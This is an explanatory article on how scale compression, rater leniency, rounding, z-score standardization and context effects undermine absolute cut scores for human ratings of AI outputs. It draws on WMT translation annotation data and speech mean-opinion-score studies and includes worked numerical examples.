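# Setting absolute standards with human ratings of AI outputs when raters use only part of the scale

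## What a cut score needs from a rating scale

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on people to score outputs such as translations, summaries and chatbot answers, usually on a scale with five or seven points. Sometimes developers use these scores to compare systems, for example to see whether a new model summarises better than the old one. At other times they need to decide whether a single output is good enough to train on, ship or accept. That decision requires a cut score, the rating at or above which an output counts as acceptable. A cut score is an absolute threshold in the units of the rating scale, so it depends on how raters use that scale. Raters often use very little of it. On a seven-point scale, a rater may give almost every output a 5, 6 or 7.

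Cut scores are common in AI development. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns documents into pairs of instructions and answers for training, scores each pair from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score at least 4. A small language model assigns the scores, but a team can apply the same rule to human scores. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for release decisions in high-stakes fields, requires a system to clear a threshold on every dimension of quality. The scores come from human reviewers, a judge model or both. The team sets each threshold, which then becomes "a number somebody has to defend". In *BankerToolBench* (2026), 21 investment bankers reviewed work by two AI models, and a readiness rating of 4 or 5 counted as acceptable.

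Some release rules come with statistical guarantees. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts judge a set of pilot answers, and the organisation uses their judgments to choose a rule for which answers the AI may release. The method sets a limit on the error rate among released answers and caps the chance of choosing a rule that exceeds it. This protects against an unlucky sample of pilot answers, but not against experts who are too lenient.

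All these rules target latent quality, which a rating should measure but nobody observes directly. A rating reflects both the output's latent quality and the rater. Raters differ in severity, the tendency to score the same outputs lower than others do; the opposite is leniency. Some show centrality, the tendency to stay in the middle categories and avoid the ends. Scale compression is the broader habit of using only a narrow part of the scale for outputs that differ widely in quality. That part can be in the middle, at the top or at the bottom.

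### Two raters who agree on every ranking

Suppose latent quality q runs from 0 to 100, and an output is acceptable if q is at least 60. Rater A scores on a 1 to 7 scale by the rule 1 + 6q/100, so the worst output gets a 1 and the best gets a 7. Rater B uses 5 + 2q/100, so the worst output gets a 5. For now, assume both raters can give fractional scores and make no errors.

A and B rank any set of outputs identically, and their ratings have a correlation of exactly 1. But an output that just meets the standard of 60 gets a 4.6 from A and a 6.2 from B. If the developer sets a shared cut score of 5, A passes only outputs with a quality of about 67 or higher, which is a little strict, while B passes everything, including outputs with a quality of zero.

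Correcting B's scores for leniency is the natural repair, but the shared cut of 5 then fails every output with a quality below 100. At a quality of 50, B's scores are two points above A's, so the correction subtracts two points from each of them. B then behaves like a third rater, C, who scores 3 + 2q/100 and shows plain centrality. C's average matches A's on any batch with a mean quality of 50, so by that test C is neither severe nor lenient. Yet C gives a 5 only when quality is 100.

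| Rater | Range of ratings used | Rating at the standard (q = 60) | Quality needed to reach a cut of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 67 |
| B | 5 to 7 | 6.2 | 0 |
| C (B minus two points) | 3 to 5 | 4.2 | 100 |

Moving the cut to 4.6, the right cut for A, doesn't work for C either, because C gives a 4.6 only at a quality of 80. Raters can share a cut only if their lines cross at the standard, and matching their averages does not make them cross there. Each rater has an intercept a and a slope b, and the right cut for that rater is a + 60b. A developer who knows both numbers can give B a separate cut of 6.2, so the compression does no harm so far.

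Raters on the same panel can differ widely in severity. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored 148 submissions from a study of creative teams working with and without AI. The strictest rater's scores averaged 3.05 and the most lenient rater's 5.36. The raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they ranked the work similarly, though far from identically. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that counts differences in level as disagreement, was close to zero. Because every rater scored every submission, the differences in severity cancel when one team is compared with another, but they would not cancel when a team is compared with a fixed standard. By the study's severity estimates, replacing the strictest rater with someone as lenient as the most lenient rater would raise the panel's average for every submission by almost 0.6 points.

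### What rounding does to a narrow scale

Raters usually have to give whole numbers. A rounded rating changes at a category boundary, the level of latent quality at which a rater becomes more likely to give one category than the one below. A's boundaries are about 17 quality points apart, and one happens to fall at 58. A cut of 5 on A's whole-number ratings is therefore very close to the true standard.

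B has only two boundaries, at 25 and 75. Category 6 covers everything between them, so B could give a 6 to an output well below the standard or to one comfortably above it. Setting a separate cut score for B doesn't solve this. If quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100, a cut at 6 wrongly passes 35 of every 100 outputs, and a cut at 7 wrongly fails 15.

A cut score needs a rater who switches from one rating to the next near the standard, but the rater doesn't have to use the whole scale. Suppose the standard is a quality of 60, and a rater gives only 5s and 6s, switching from 5 to 6 at exactly 60. This extreme compression makes the ratings nearly useless for ranking outputs, but they still identify perfectly which outputs meet the standard. A thumbs-up button works the same way when users press it for exactly the answers that meet the standard.

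Labeling the points on a rating scale is one way to place the standard on it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgments, gives an example of a five-point scale on which 3 means acceptable but nothing special and 2 means partially correct but confusing or incomplete. With those labels, the standard should lie between 2 and 3, and a developer who keeps only 4s and 5s is applying a higher one. The wording alone doesn't guarantee that a given rater switches from 2 to 3 at the intended quality.

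### When averaging recovers the detail

Whether collecting more ratings makes up for their coarseness depends, somewhat counterintuitively, on how noisy they are.

Suppose an output has a quality of exactly 60, and B's impression of it before rounding is 6.2. If B is perfectly consistent, every rating is a 6, and a thousand ratings give no more information than one. If B's impression varies from one occasion to the next, some impressions land above 6.5 and become 7s, and a few land below 5.5 and become 5s. The mix of ratings then begins to show where the output lies between those boundaries.

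Instruments that round their readings have the same problem. In *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements*, Rapp, Dawson and Goyal (2018) studied how to estimate a constant signal from repeated, rounded measurements. When the noise is tiny compared with the rounding step, all the readings agree unless the signal happens to lie near a boundary. Their mean is then no more informative than any one of them, and more sophisticated estimators do no better. One remedy is dither, which means adding a known random offset before rounding and subtracting it afterwards. Rapp and colleagues find that dither helps when the standard deviation of the noise is below roughly one third of a rounding step. Above that level, the noise already in the signal makes dither unnecessary.

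On a scale of whole numbers, a third of a step is a third of a rating point. The table applies this to B, assuming normally distributed noise and a top category of 7. It shows the value that the average rating of an output with a true quality of 60 would approach as the number of ratings grows.

| Noise in B's impression (standard deviation, in rating points) | Long-run average rating | Quality implied by B's line |
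|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.00 | 50 |
| 0.17 | 6.04 | 52 |
| 0.33 | 6.17 | 58 |
| 0.50 | 6.19 | 60 |
| 1.00 | 6.09 | 55 |

With little noise, the average stays at 6 and the output looks ten quality points worse than it is. Noise of around a third to a half of a rating point restores most of the lost detail. A full point of noise, shown in the last row, causes a different error. Some impressions fall above 7.5, but the scale has no 8, so B records a 7. Low impressions aren't capped in this way, so the average falls. This ceiling effect is especially likely with a lenient, compressed rater because the standard lies so near the top of the scale.

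Human raters can't be dithered in the engineering sense, because no one can add a known offset to a rater's impression before the rater rounds it. A panel whose members place the boundaries between ratings differently spreads its ratings in a somewhat similar way. But a plain average over the panel mixes the useful detail with differences in rater severity, and separating the two requires a statistical model of the raters.

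Averaging also requires independent errors. A person who scores the same answer twice in an afternoon may remember the first score. Model judges can be worse. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that one system repeated its numerical scores exactly in five datasets. Averaging a rater's scores also does not change that rater's intercept, so a hundred ratings from a lenient rater give a precise average that is still too lenient.

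### The price of a shallow slope

Where there is enough noise to blur the rounding, and the ends of the scale are far enough away, the cost of compression follows from a short calculation. Write a rating as

rating = a + bq + error,

where the error has standard deviation s. To turn an average of n independent ratings back into quality, subtract a and divide by b. The error in the average is s/√n, and dividing by b carries over to it:

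error in quality units ≈ s / (b√n).

A's slope is 0.06 rating points per quality point and B's is 0.02. If s is half a rating point for both, one rating from A estimates quality with a standard error of about 8 quality points, and one rating from B with a standard error of 25. Reducing the standard error to 5 quality points takes about 3 ratings from A and 25 from B. With equal noise, B always needs nine times as many ratings as A, because B's slope is a third as steep and the number of ratings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the slope. Rounding adds roughly a twelfth of a squared rating point to the variance, which in this example raises the number of ratings needed from each rater by about a third.

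The assumption of equal noise may not hold. Noise can enter at two places. A rater may misjudge the output, reading a 60 as a 70 because she missed an error, or she may judge it correctly but be inconsistent in choosing the number. If all of B's noise comes from misjudging quality, B's narrow scale shrinks the noise along with the signal. B's s is then a third of A's, the ratio s/b is the same for both, and B would need no extra ratings if B could rate in fractions. In whole numbers, however, B's noise has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.17 of a rating point, which is the second row of the table above, where unlimited averaging still puts a quality of 60 at 52. A compressed rater therefore either needs more ratings or introduces a bias that more ratings do not remove.

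Estimating b requires an outside reference for quality. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* used average human scores as the reference for model judges. When one judge, Jev, scored how funny texts were, the slope against the human scores was only 0.202. A slope that low can reflect either compression or poor tracking of humour, because a regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The distribution of Jev's scores is separate evidence of compression, since 59% of them fell between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 20% of the human averages. On relevance, Jev's scores were more spread out than the human ones. Human raters may well vary by task in the same way, so a slope estimated on one kind of output may not hold on another.

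### Narrow ratings from a narrow batch

A rater may give similar ratings because the outputs really were alike. Range restriction is a narrow spread of quality among the outputs rated. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* defines it for personnel tests as a smaller standard deviation in the sample than in the population. But Uto, Tsuruta and colleagues (2024), in *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric*, use "range restriction" for scale compression, a rater's reluctance to use the full scale.

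Range restriction lowers correlations even when raters use the scale well. The standard correction is Thorndike's, which Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) set out in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. Let r be the correlation in the restricted sample, ρ the correlation in the full population, and k the standard deviation of quality in the sample divided by that in the population. Then

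ρ = (r/k) / √(1 + r²(1/k² − 1)).

The formula works upwards, from the restricted figure to the full one. Turned round, it predicts how far a correlation will fall:

r = kρ / √(1 − ρ² + k²ρ²).

Suppose ratings correlate at 0.80 with latent quality across everything a model produces. If the spread of quality is halved (k = 0.5) and the raters stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.40/√0.52, or about 0.55. At a correlation of 0.80, differences in quality account for 64% of the variance in ratings and noise for 36%. Halving the spread cuts the quality part to a quarter, from 64 to 16, and leaves the noise at 36. Quality then accounts for 16/52 of the variance, or 31%, and the square root of that is 0.55.

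The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter along it, and both assumptions are less likely to hold when ratings pile up at 7. Pfaffel and colleagues note that even then, corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones. In their simulations, another method worked better for outcomes with only two values, such as pass and fail. It fills in the missing outcomes statistically before computing the correlation.

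This matters in AI work because outputs have often been filtered before they reach human raters. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt used the phrase "time-honoured fallacy" for the practice of judging an entrance examination by how well it predicted the order of merit among those it had let in. Judging raters by their correlation on only the outputs that passed the filter repeats this mistake.

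Compression can also lower a correlation, but only when there is noise or rounding. If B has the same noise as A, and A's ratings correlate at 0.80 with quality, B's correlate at about 0.41. Without noise or rounding, B's correlation is perfect. A low correlation in a narrow set of ratings is therefore ambiguous, and so is the narrowness. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark in which people scored AI-generated videos for physical realism, treated a standard deviation below 0.3 on a 1 to 5 scale as a warning sign. It removed annotators only when several signals looked wrong together, and dropped 107 of 459 annotators. That caution seems right, since someone who happened to see thirty equally good videos should give thirty similar scores.

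Mixing in some plainly bad outputs and checking whether the ratings spread is usually a helpful test of a suspect rater, but it can also change how the rater uses the scale. The bad outputs may raise the ratings of mediocre ones. This is a context effect, a change in an output's rating caused by the other outputs rated alongside it. An example or number seen at the start can also influence later ratings, which is called anchoring. And the same person may apply the scale differently in March and in June, which is called rater drift. Each of these effects can change a rater's intercept or slope, and the correct cut score changes with them.

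### Ranking well and holding a standard

Correlation is unaffected by the intercept and the slope, as long as the slope is positive, because adding a constant to every rating or multiplying them all by a positive number leaves it unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about language models that grade essays on a scale of 0 to 1000, where a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a judge whose ratings are 30 points above the human scale or 190 below it. The same arithmetic applies to human raters.

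Agreement on pass and fail labels may not show that raters set the standard at the right level, since even a unanimous panel can be too lenient. In *BankerToolBench*, work that one banker found acceptable was 3.68 times as likely to satisfy a second banker as work that the first had rejected. This is good evidence that bankers see some of the same merits, but one banker could still accept far more work than another. Writing about staff appraisals, Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla (2026) caution in *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* that measures of consistency and agreement cannot by themselves show that ratings are accurate.

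This hardly matters for much of AI training. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on rankings. He points out that the preferred answer in a pair only has to beat the alternative, and that models can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Such rankings don't help a developer who wants to filter out wrong answers. Because pairwise comparison records only which of two outputs is better, it avoids the rater's intercept and slope but also contains no standard. The same wins and losses could come from a batch in which every output is acceptable or from one in which none is. The standard has to come from outside the comparisons, for instance from calibration items, which are outputs of agreed standing that every rater scores. If B gives a 6.2 to an output that experts have already placed exactly at the standard, then 6.2 is B's cut score.

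## Translation scores: the same sentences rated by many people

When two raters score different outputs, a gap between their averages could come from the raters or from the outputs. In one public machine translation dataset, the two can be separated. The data come from the annual evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which people score the output of competing translation systems. In 2022 the organisers asked annotators in six language pairs to score a common set of up to 100 segments, usually sentences, besides their other work. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, analysed the scores of the 8 to 17 annotators per language pair who finished the common set and at least one further batch. Within a language pair, everyone saw the same translations in the same order, with the same surrounding text, so any differences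 in the scores come from the annotators.

The annotators used a slider from 0 to 100 with seven evenly spaced tick marks. Four marks were labeled, from bottom to top, "nonsense", "some meaning preserved", "most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes" and "perfect". WMT called the shared segments calibration sets, but nobody had agreed beforehand what score each segment deserved. The data can therefore show how far annotators differ, but not which of them is right.

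### How differently people used one slider

In the English–Japanese set, one annotator never scored below 52, although most of the others gave some segments less than 25. Another scored mostly at the two extremes. A third used nearly the whole scale but gave many high scores and few low ones. Some annotators used more than 40 different scores for the 95 distinct segments, while one used just 13. Of that annotator's 100 scores, 53 were between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, with one each at 41 and 49.

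The annotator with the narrowest range used only the scores from 83 to 87, and gave 51 of 100 segments an 85. On sliders of this kind, one point can be as little as six pixels on the screen, so this person's range may have been about 24 pixels wide. Some of the variation within it could come from imprecise mouse movements.

Suppose a developer accepts every translation with a score of at least 85. Then 80 of this annotator's 100 segments pass. If the cut is raised to 86, only 29 pass, and if it is lowered to 84, 98 pass. For the annotator with 13 distinct scores, the same 53 segments pass at any cut from 70 to 98. Both annotators treated the 101-point scale as a handful of categories, but only the second left a wide gap between scores where a developer could safely place a cut.

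A narrow range of quality in the batch can't fully explain why the annotator never scored below 52, since others gave the same segments much lower scores. But the common set lacked terrible translations. In their other batches, annotators saw translations that WMT had deliberately garbled to check their attention, and most annotators scored these close to zero. So an annotator who never uses the bottom of the scale for ordinary output may still use it for gibberish.

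These habits seem fairly stable. Knowles and Lo compared each annotator's scores on the common set with the same person's scores on later batches, leaving out the garbled items. Judging by eye, they found much the same range, shape and clustering. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn a rater's habits from 100 segments and then correct that rater's scores on the next thousand.

The annotators also disagreed about which translations were better. Raters A and B in the previous section ranked every output identically, so two numbers per rater were enough to make their scores agree. For English–Japanese, the median rank correlation between two annotators was 0.25, and the highest for any pair was 0.69. Median correlations in the other language pairs ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech. The annotator who never went below 52 had a correlation of −0.10 with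 the one who used 13 scores, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the first annotator's leniency were corrected, their averages would match, but they would still disagree about almost every segment.

### Scores that gather at the tick marks

Annotators who used only a few scores mostly chose them based on the slider's marks. In 2022 the marks were at 0, 16.7, 33.3, 50, 66.7, 83.3 and 100, and the clustered scores in the English–Japanese set fell near those marks or halfway between them. In earlier years the marks were at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and scores tended to cluster there instead. The annotator who used 13 distinct scores stayed almost entirely near 33, 67 and 100, three of the four labelled marks.

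Redesigning the slider can therefore change which translations pass. If an annotator always moves to the nearest mark and thinks a translation is worth about 70, it gets a 75 on the older slider and a 67 on the newer one. With a cut score of 70, the same translation passes one year and fails the next, even though the annotator's opinion of it hasn't changed.

Knowles and Lo think it is reasonable for annotators who see a continuous slider to use all of it, and for annotators who see labels to stay close to them. They suggest telling annotators which to do, or showing them example translations with expected scores, but they can't tell from their data whether either would work. Using a few fixed categories instead of a slider has worked poorly before. WMT used five-point scales in 2006 and 2007, and its organisers reported that some annotators followed their own rules of thumb while others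 scored translations relative to one another. Agreement was poor, and WMT switched to asking people to rank outputs.

A few segments appeared twice in some of the common sets. For most annotators, the median difference between the two scores was 5 points or less, but for some it was as high as 29. Annotators whose scores clustered at the marks often gave nearly the same score again but occasionally moved one or two marks, or about 17 or 33 points. These figures are rough because they come from only five to seven repeated segments. A larger collection of repeated sentences from 2018 to 2020, which annotators scored without any surrounding text, has a median difference of zero and no detectable average shift, though individual pairs of scores differ by as much as 100 points. Errors like these cancel out when WMT averages hundreds of scores per system, but not when a developer is deciding whether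 to accept a single translation.

### What z-scores can and can't repair

WMT has long tried to remove differences in scale use by standardizing scores. For a score x from an annotator whose scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the standardized score, or z-score, is

z = (x − μ)/σ.

Standardizing each rater's scores works perfectly on raters A and B. Given three outputs with qualities of 40, 60 and 80, A scores them 3.4, 4.6 and 5.8, and B scores them 5.8, 6.2 and 6.6. Both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Subtracting the mean removes B's leniency, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the compression.

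The conversion doesn't change the shape of a distribution. Suppose one annotator scores four translations 0, 0, 100 and 100, and another scores them 20, 40, 60 and 80. The first set becomes −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the second becomes −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The annotators' rankings don't contradict each other, yet the third translation's converted score is 1 for the first annotator and 0.45 for the second. Using a different mean and standard deviation couldn't make the two sets match, because the first would still have only two distinct values and the second would have four.

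The 2022 data contain much worse cases. The annotator who used only scores from 83 to 87 had a mean of about 85.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.78, based on the published counts. If this person moves the slider by one point, the standardized score changes by 1.3 standard deviations. An annotator with a standard deviation of 20 would have to move it by 26 points to produce the same change. Standardization stretches the scores of a rater who uses a narrow range, whether or not the small differences between those scores mean anything.

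The annotator with 13 distinct scores has the opposite problem. Their scores had a mean of about 79 and a standard deviation of about 24, so a 100 becomes a z-score of only 0.9. If a developer set the cut at a z-score of 1, every translation this annotator scored would fail, including the 53 given a 100. The same cut would pass 29 segments from the annotator who never gave a score above 87.

### How standardizing erases the standard

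Z-scores can remove the information that a cut score needs, even when two annotators use the slider in exactly the same way. For example, one may happen to receive three good translations and the other three bad ones.

| Translations received | Raw scores | Mean | z-scores | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85, 90, 95 | 90 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0 |
| Bad | 15, 20, 25 | 20 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 0 |

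After standardization, the two batches look identical, and the translation with a raw score of 25 ranks above the one with an 85. Standardization removes the whole 70-point gap between the batches as if it came from rater leniency, when all of it came from translation quality.

WMT's older procedure gave some protection against this. Annotators scored isolated sentences in random order, and a batch usually contained equal proportions from every system, so one person's batch was about as good as another's. In 2019 WMT began to show sentences within their documents. An annotator then scored a run of sentences from one system before moving on, so a batch of one or two hundred segments could no longer cover all systems evenly. Some of WMT's z-scores use a separate mean for each batch, so the same raw score from the same person can have different z-scores in different batches. When Knowles and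 Lo compared annotators' raw scores with z-scores they computed this way, the rank correlation was usually above 0.9 but fell as low as 0.76. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *MQM Re-Annotation* that Knowles had already shown that normalizing scores in the wrong setting can do harm.

Evenly mixed batches solve the ranking problem but don't restore the absolute standard. If every system improved by 20 points from one year to the next, the average z-score would be zero in both years.

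### Standardizing on the shared segments

Knowles and Lo recommend computing each annotator's mean and standard deviation from the common segments and using them to standardize that person's other scores. Since everyone has scored the same common translations, differences between these means can't come from some annotators being given better translations than others. If both annotators in the table average 60 on the common set, with a standard deviation of 20, the good translations get z-scores of 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, and the bad ones get −2.25, −2 and −1.75, which restores the correct order.

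A z-score of zero now always means that a translation is as good as the average common segment, but the average common segment might be unacceptable. Someone still has to decide where the standard falls among the common segments before a developer can shift annotators' scores to match it, and WMT didn't ask anyone to make that decision. The method also doesn't change the shape of any annotator's score distribution.

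The common set takes up a larger share of an annotator's work when that person scores fewer other segments. Eight annotators completed the English–Chinese set, and the median annotator went on to score 3,600 more segments, so the 100 common segments added less than 3% to that person's work. For English–Japanese, 17 annotators completed the set and the median annotator scored 800 more segments, so the common set was about 11% of that person's total. Those 17 people also produced 1,700 scores for only 95 distinct translations, which left less time to score other text. For English–Czech, ten people completed the common set and no further batches.

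WMT chose the common segments at random, and each set came from only 8 to 15 excerpts translated by 6 to 12 systems. Knowles and Lo think it may be better to choose segments deliberately to cover the range of quality annotators will see. For annotators who scored a lot, the mean on the common set was often close to their overall mean, which suggests that the random sets were reasonably representative. The means of individual batches varied more, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of that came from inconsistent annotators and how much from differences in quality. It is also unknown whether annotators change how they use the scale when later batches are better or worse than the common set. If they do, the two numbers would no longer describe their scoring accurately. Dropping annotators who correlate poorly with the rest could also remove legitimate disagreement, for instance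 between speakers of different dialects.

### Marking errors before giving a score

WMT has since adopted error span annotation, which *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Annotators first highlight each error in a translation and mark it as minor or major. They then move a slider from 0 to 100, with their highlights still in view. Before starting, they work through a tutorial that prescribes scores for simple examples. A correct translation gets 100, one with a slightly wrong word gets 80, and one with a badly wrong phrase gets 20. A translation that has no errors but sounds unnatural gets about 70. Annotators can't continue until they have completed these examples correctly, so everyone begins with the same few reference points on the scale.

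Kocmi and colleagues tested the method on English–German output from 12 systems and a human translator. Eight bilingual annotators marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, and a second group of ten translators marked 1.00. Yet the second group's average score was slightly higher, at 84.5 against 81.8. The groups differed greatly in what they counted as an error, or at least in what they thought worth highlighting, but their average scores were close. That is a good sign for a developer with a cut score, although group averages can hide large differences between individuals.

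Scores for individual segments were less consistent. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.48, and when annotators repeated the work two months later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.40. The method ranked about 95% of system pairs in the same order as an independent expert evaluation, while the older slider scores agreed with that evaluation on fewer pairs. But Kocmi and colleagues had no second set of slider scores from the older method to compare, so we can't tell from the experiment whether marking errors first makes people use the scale more similarly.

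### Agreement and scale use in 2025

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger use of error span annotation, covering 14 language pairs. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), the slider's guidance had become shorter, with 0 for "broken", 33 for "flawed", 66 for "good" and 100 for "perfect". All annotators for a language pair also completed the same control task, so WMT now routinely collects scores from many people for the same translations. WMT's official rankings use plain averages of the raw scores.

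Two language pairs have several annotators in both the 2022 and the 2025 data. For English–Japanese, the typical correlation between annotators was 0.27 in 2022 and 0.28 in 2025. For English–Chinese, it was 0.15 in 2022 and 0.23 in 2025. The comparison is loose because the texts, systems and annotators had all changed, and the segments had grown from sentences to paragraphs of around 100 words. It gives little reason to think that error marking has removed the differences between annotators.

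Across all language pairs in 2025, agreement on the control tasks ranged from 0.17 to 0.96. Much of that variation seems to come from how far apart the systems were.

| Language pair | Annotators | Highest and lowest average score | Correlation on control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Bhojpuri | 4 | 94.9 and 1.7 | 0.85 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 78.5 and 0.9 | 0.96 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 87.5 and 10.5 | 0.69 |
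| English–Serbian | 4 | 94.2 and 41.8 | 0.57 |
| English–Estonian | 8 | 83.1 and 32.4 | 0.53 |
| English–Russian | 6 | 83.4 and 56.2 | 0.36 |
| English–Italian | 7 | 79.4 and 53.4 | 0.51 |
| English–Japanese | 40 | 89.2 and 67.8 | 0.28 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 88.4 and 70.5 | 0.23 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 7 | 92.9 and 80.1 | 0.35 |
| English–Ukrainian | 2 | 90.3 and 79.8 | 0.64 |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 9.8 and 0.5 | 0.17 |

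Range restriction produces this pattern. Many systems answered in Modern Standard Arabic when the task called for Egyptian, and annotators can easily agree that such output is far worse than a good Egyptian translation. Choosing between two decent Chinese translations is harder. English–Ukrainian is an exception, but its figure comes from a single pair of annotators. A developer who read the correlations as a measure of annotators' skill would probably trust the Arabic panel too much and the Chinese panel too little.

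The Maasai scores show the risk of reading ratings as absolute quality. Translations by professional human translators averaged only 9.6 out of 100, just behind the best system. The organisers conclude that translation into Maasai is largely unusable and note that systems often produced Swahili instead, but that doesn't explain the low score for the human translations. Those translations may have been poor, or the four annotators may have been extremely severe. Even strong agreement among the annotators could not settle which, and their agreement on the control task was very low. Kocmi and colleagues themselves caution against comparing absolute scores across languages, because the annotators, systems and source texts differ.

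### WMT's own cut score

The general translation task of WMT (2026) moved to a contrastive version of error span annotation. Annotators still mark errors and give scores from 0 to 100, but they see three systems' translations at once, according to the score-prediction task of WMT (2026). Each score may therefore depend partly on the other two translations.

The same evaluation, WMT (2026), also introduced an absolute standard in a new task, where automatic systems try to identify translations that someone could publish without further work. A translation counts as free of errors if its human score is at least 85 and the annotator has marked no errors. On the scale in the 2024 tutorial, 85 is just above the score for a translation with one slightly wrong word. WMT warns that the threshold is sensitive to how annotators score and how organisers calibrate the scores, and tells participants to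 check it before applying it to scores from elsewhere.

Annotators miss many errors, so requiring that a translation have no marked errors gives only limited protection against lenient scoring. Riley and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations under a more detailed protocol, then review their own annotations. In the review, the translators marked new errors equal to 41% of their original total for English–German and 30% for Chinese–English, and deleted only about a tenth of the old ones. The same person marks the errors and gives the score, so an annotator who overlooks a mistake is also likely to score the translation too high, and the translation can then pass both tests.

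## Speech listening tests: scores that move with the comparison set

Researchers who test synthetic speech have measured how much one output's score can depend on the other outputs in the test. WMT now runs this risk because it shows annotators three translations at once. In the most common speech test, listeners rate short clips one at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and the average rating is the system's mean opinion score, or MOS. A MOS of 4.2 depends on both the system itself and which other systems were in the test.

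### From 187 systems to the best 11

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, began with ratings that 304 listeners had given to 187 systems in one test. The systems covered more than a decade of progress, and a few were recordings of real people. Cooper and Yamagishi then ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, using clips from the original test and fresh groups of listeners. Nobody took part in more than one of the new tests, so the people who rated the top 11 hadn't heard the worse systems.

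| Systems in the test | Listeners | Largest fall in a system's score | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 64 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 64 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 48 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.28 | 25 |

In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a 1. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s. The last-place system's score fell by 1.28 points, almost a third of the distance from 1 to 5. The best systems' scores barely changed, and the largest gain in any of the tests was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. Listeners tend to use the whole scale regardless of how good or bad the samples are, which is called range-equalizing bias.

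Some of the fall would have happened even with the same comparison set, because picking the systems with the highest scores favors those that were lucky in the original test, and luck tends not to repeat. The system that lost 1.28 points probably never belonged in the top 11, since it also came last among the synthesis systems in the 23-system test. But luck can't explain much of the loss. Each original score averages 304 ratings, and the standard deviation of ratings on a 1 to 5 scale can't exceed 2, so the standard error is at most about 0.11. A stricter panel doesn't explain the fall either, because it would have lowered the best systems' scores too.

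The stretched scale made it easier to tell good systems apart. Of the 55 pairs among the top 11 systems, only 2 differed significantly in the original test, compared with 25 in the smallest one. These counts may overstate the gain, because Cooper and Yamagishi corrected for the number of comparisons. The original test's 187 systems form 17,391 pairs, so if they corrected each test for all its own pairs, a difference had to be much larger to be significant in that test. They advise researchers who want to separate similar systems to compare them within a narrow range of quality, and warn that the worst systems may then score much lower.

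Range-equalizing bias is the reverse of scale compression, but both make a fixed cut score unsafe. Rater B in the earlier example used only three ratings for outputs of every quality, while these listeners used all five for systems that were all fairly good. A developer who knows B's slope and intercept can adjust the cut score, but when a listener stretches the scale, the slope and intercept change with every batch. Stretching has much the same effect as converting ratings to z-scores, except that it happens before the developer sees any numbers.

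### Range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed a theory that predicts such shifts. It came from experiments in which people rated simple things such as the heaviness of weights, the size of squares and the sweetness of lemonade. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes each judgment as a compromise between an item's position in the range and its position in the ranking:

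J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is the item's distance above the worst item, divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is its percentile rank, which in a small batch is the share of the other items that are worse. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and Parducci uses 0.5 for his predictions. J also runs from 0 to 1, so on a 1 to 5 scale the rating is 1 + 4J.

Suppose a listener rates five clips with qualities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The clip with a quality of 70 is three quarters of the way up the range, and three of the four other clips are worse, so R and F are both 0.75 and the rating is 4.0. If the other four clips instead have qualities of 50, 75, 80 and 100, the same clip is only 40% of the way up the range, and one of the four others is worse. J is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325, and the rating falls to 2.3.

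| Batch | Predicted ratings, from worst clip to best | Clips that pass a cut of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 70 and 90 |
| 50, 70, 75, 80, 100 | 1.0, 2.3, 3.0, 3.7, 5.0 | 100 only |

With a cut score of 4, the clip with a quality of 70 passes in the first batch, while clips with qualities of 75 and 80 fail in the second. The change in range accounts for 0.7 of the 1.7-point fall, and the change in rank accounts for the other 1.0. The value of w makes little difference in this example, because the fall would be 1.4 points if only range counted and 2.0 if only rank counted.

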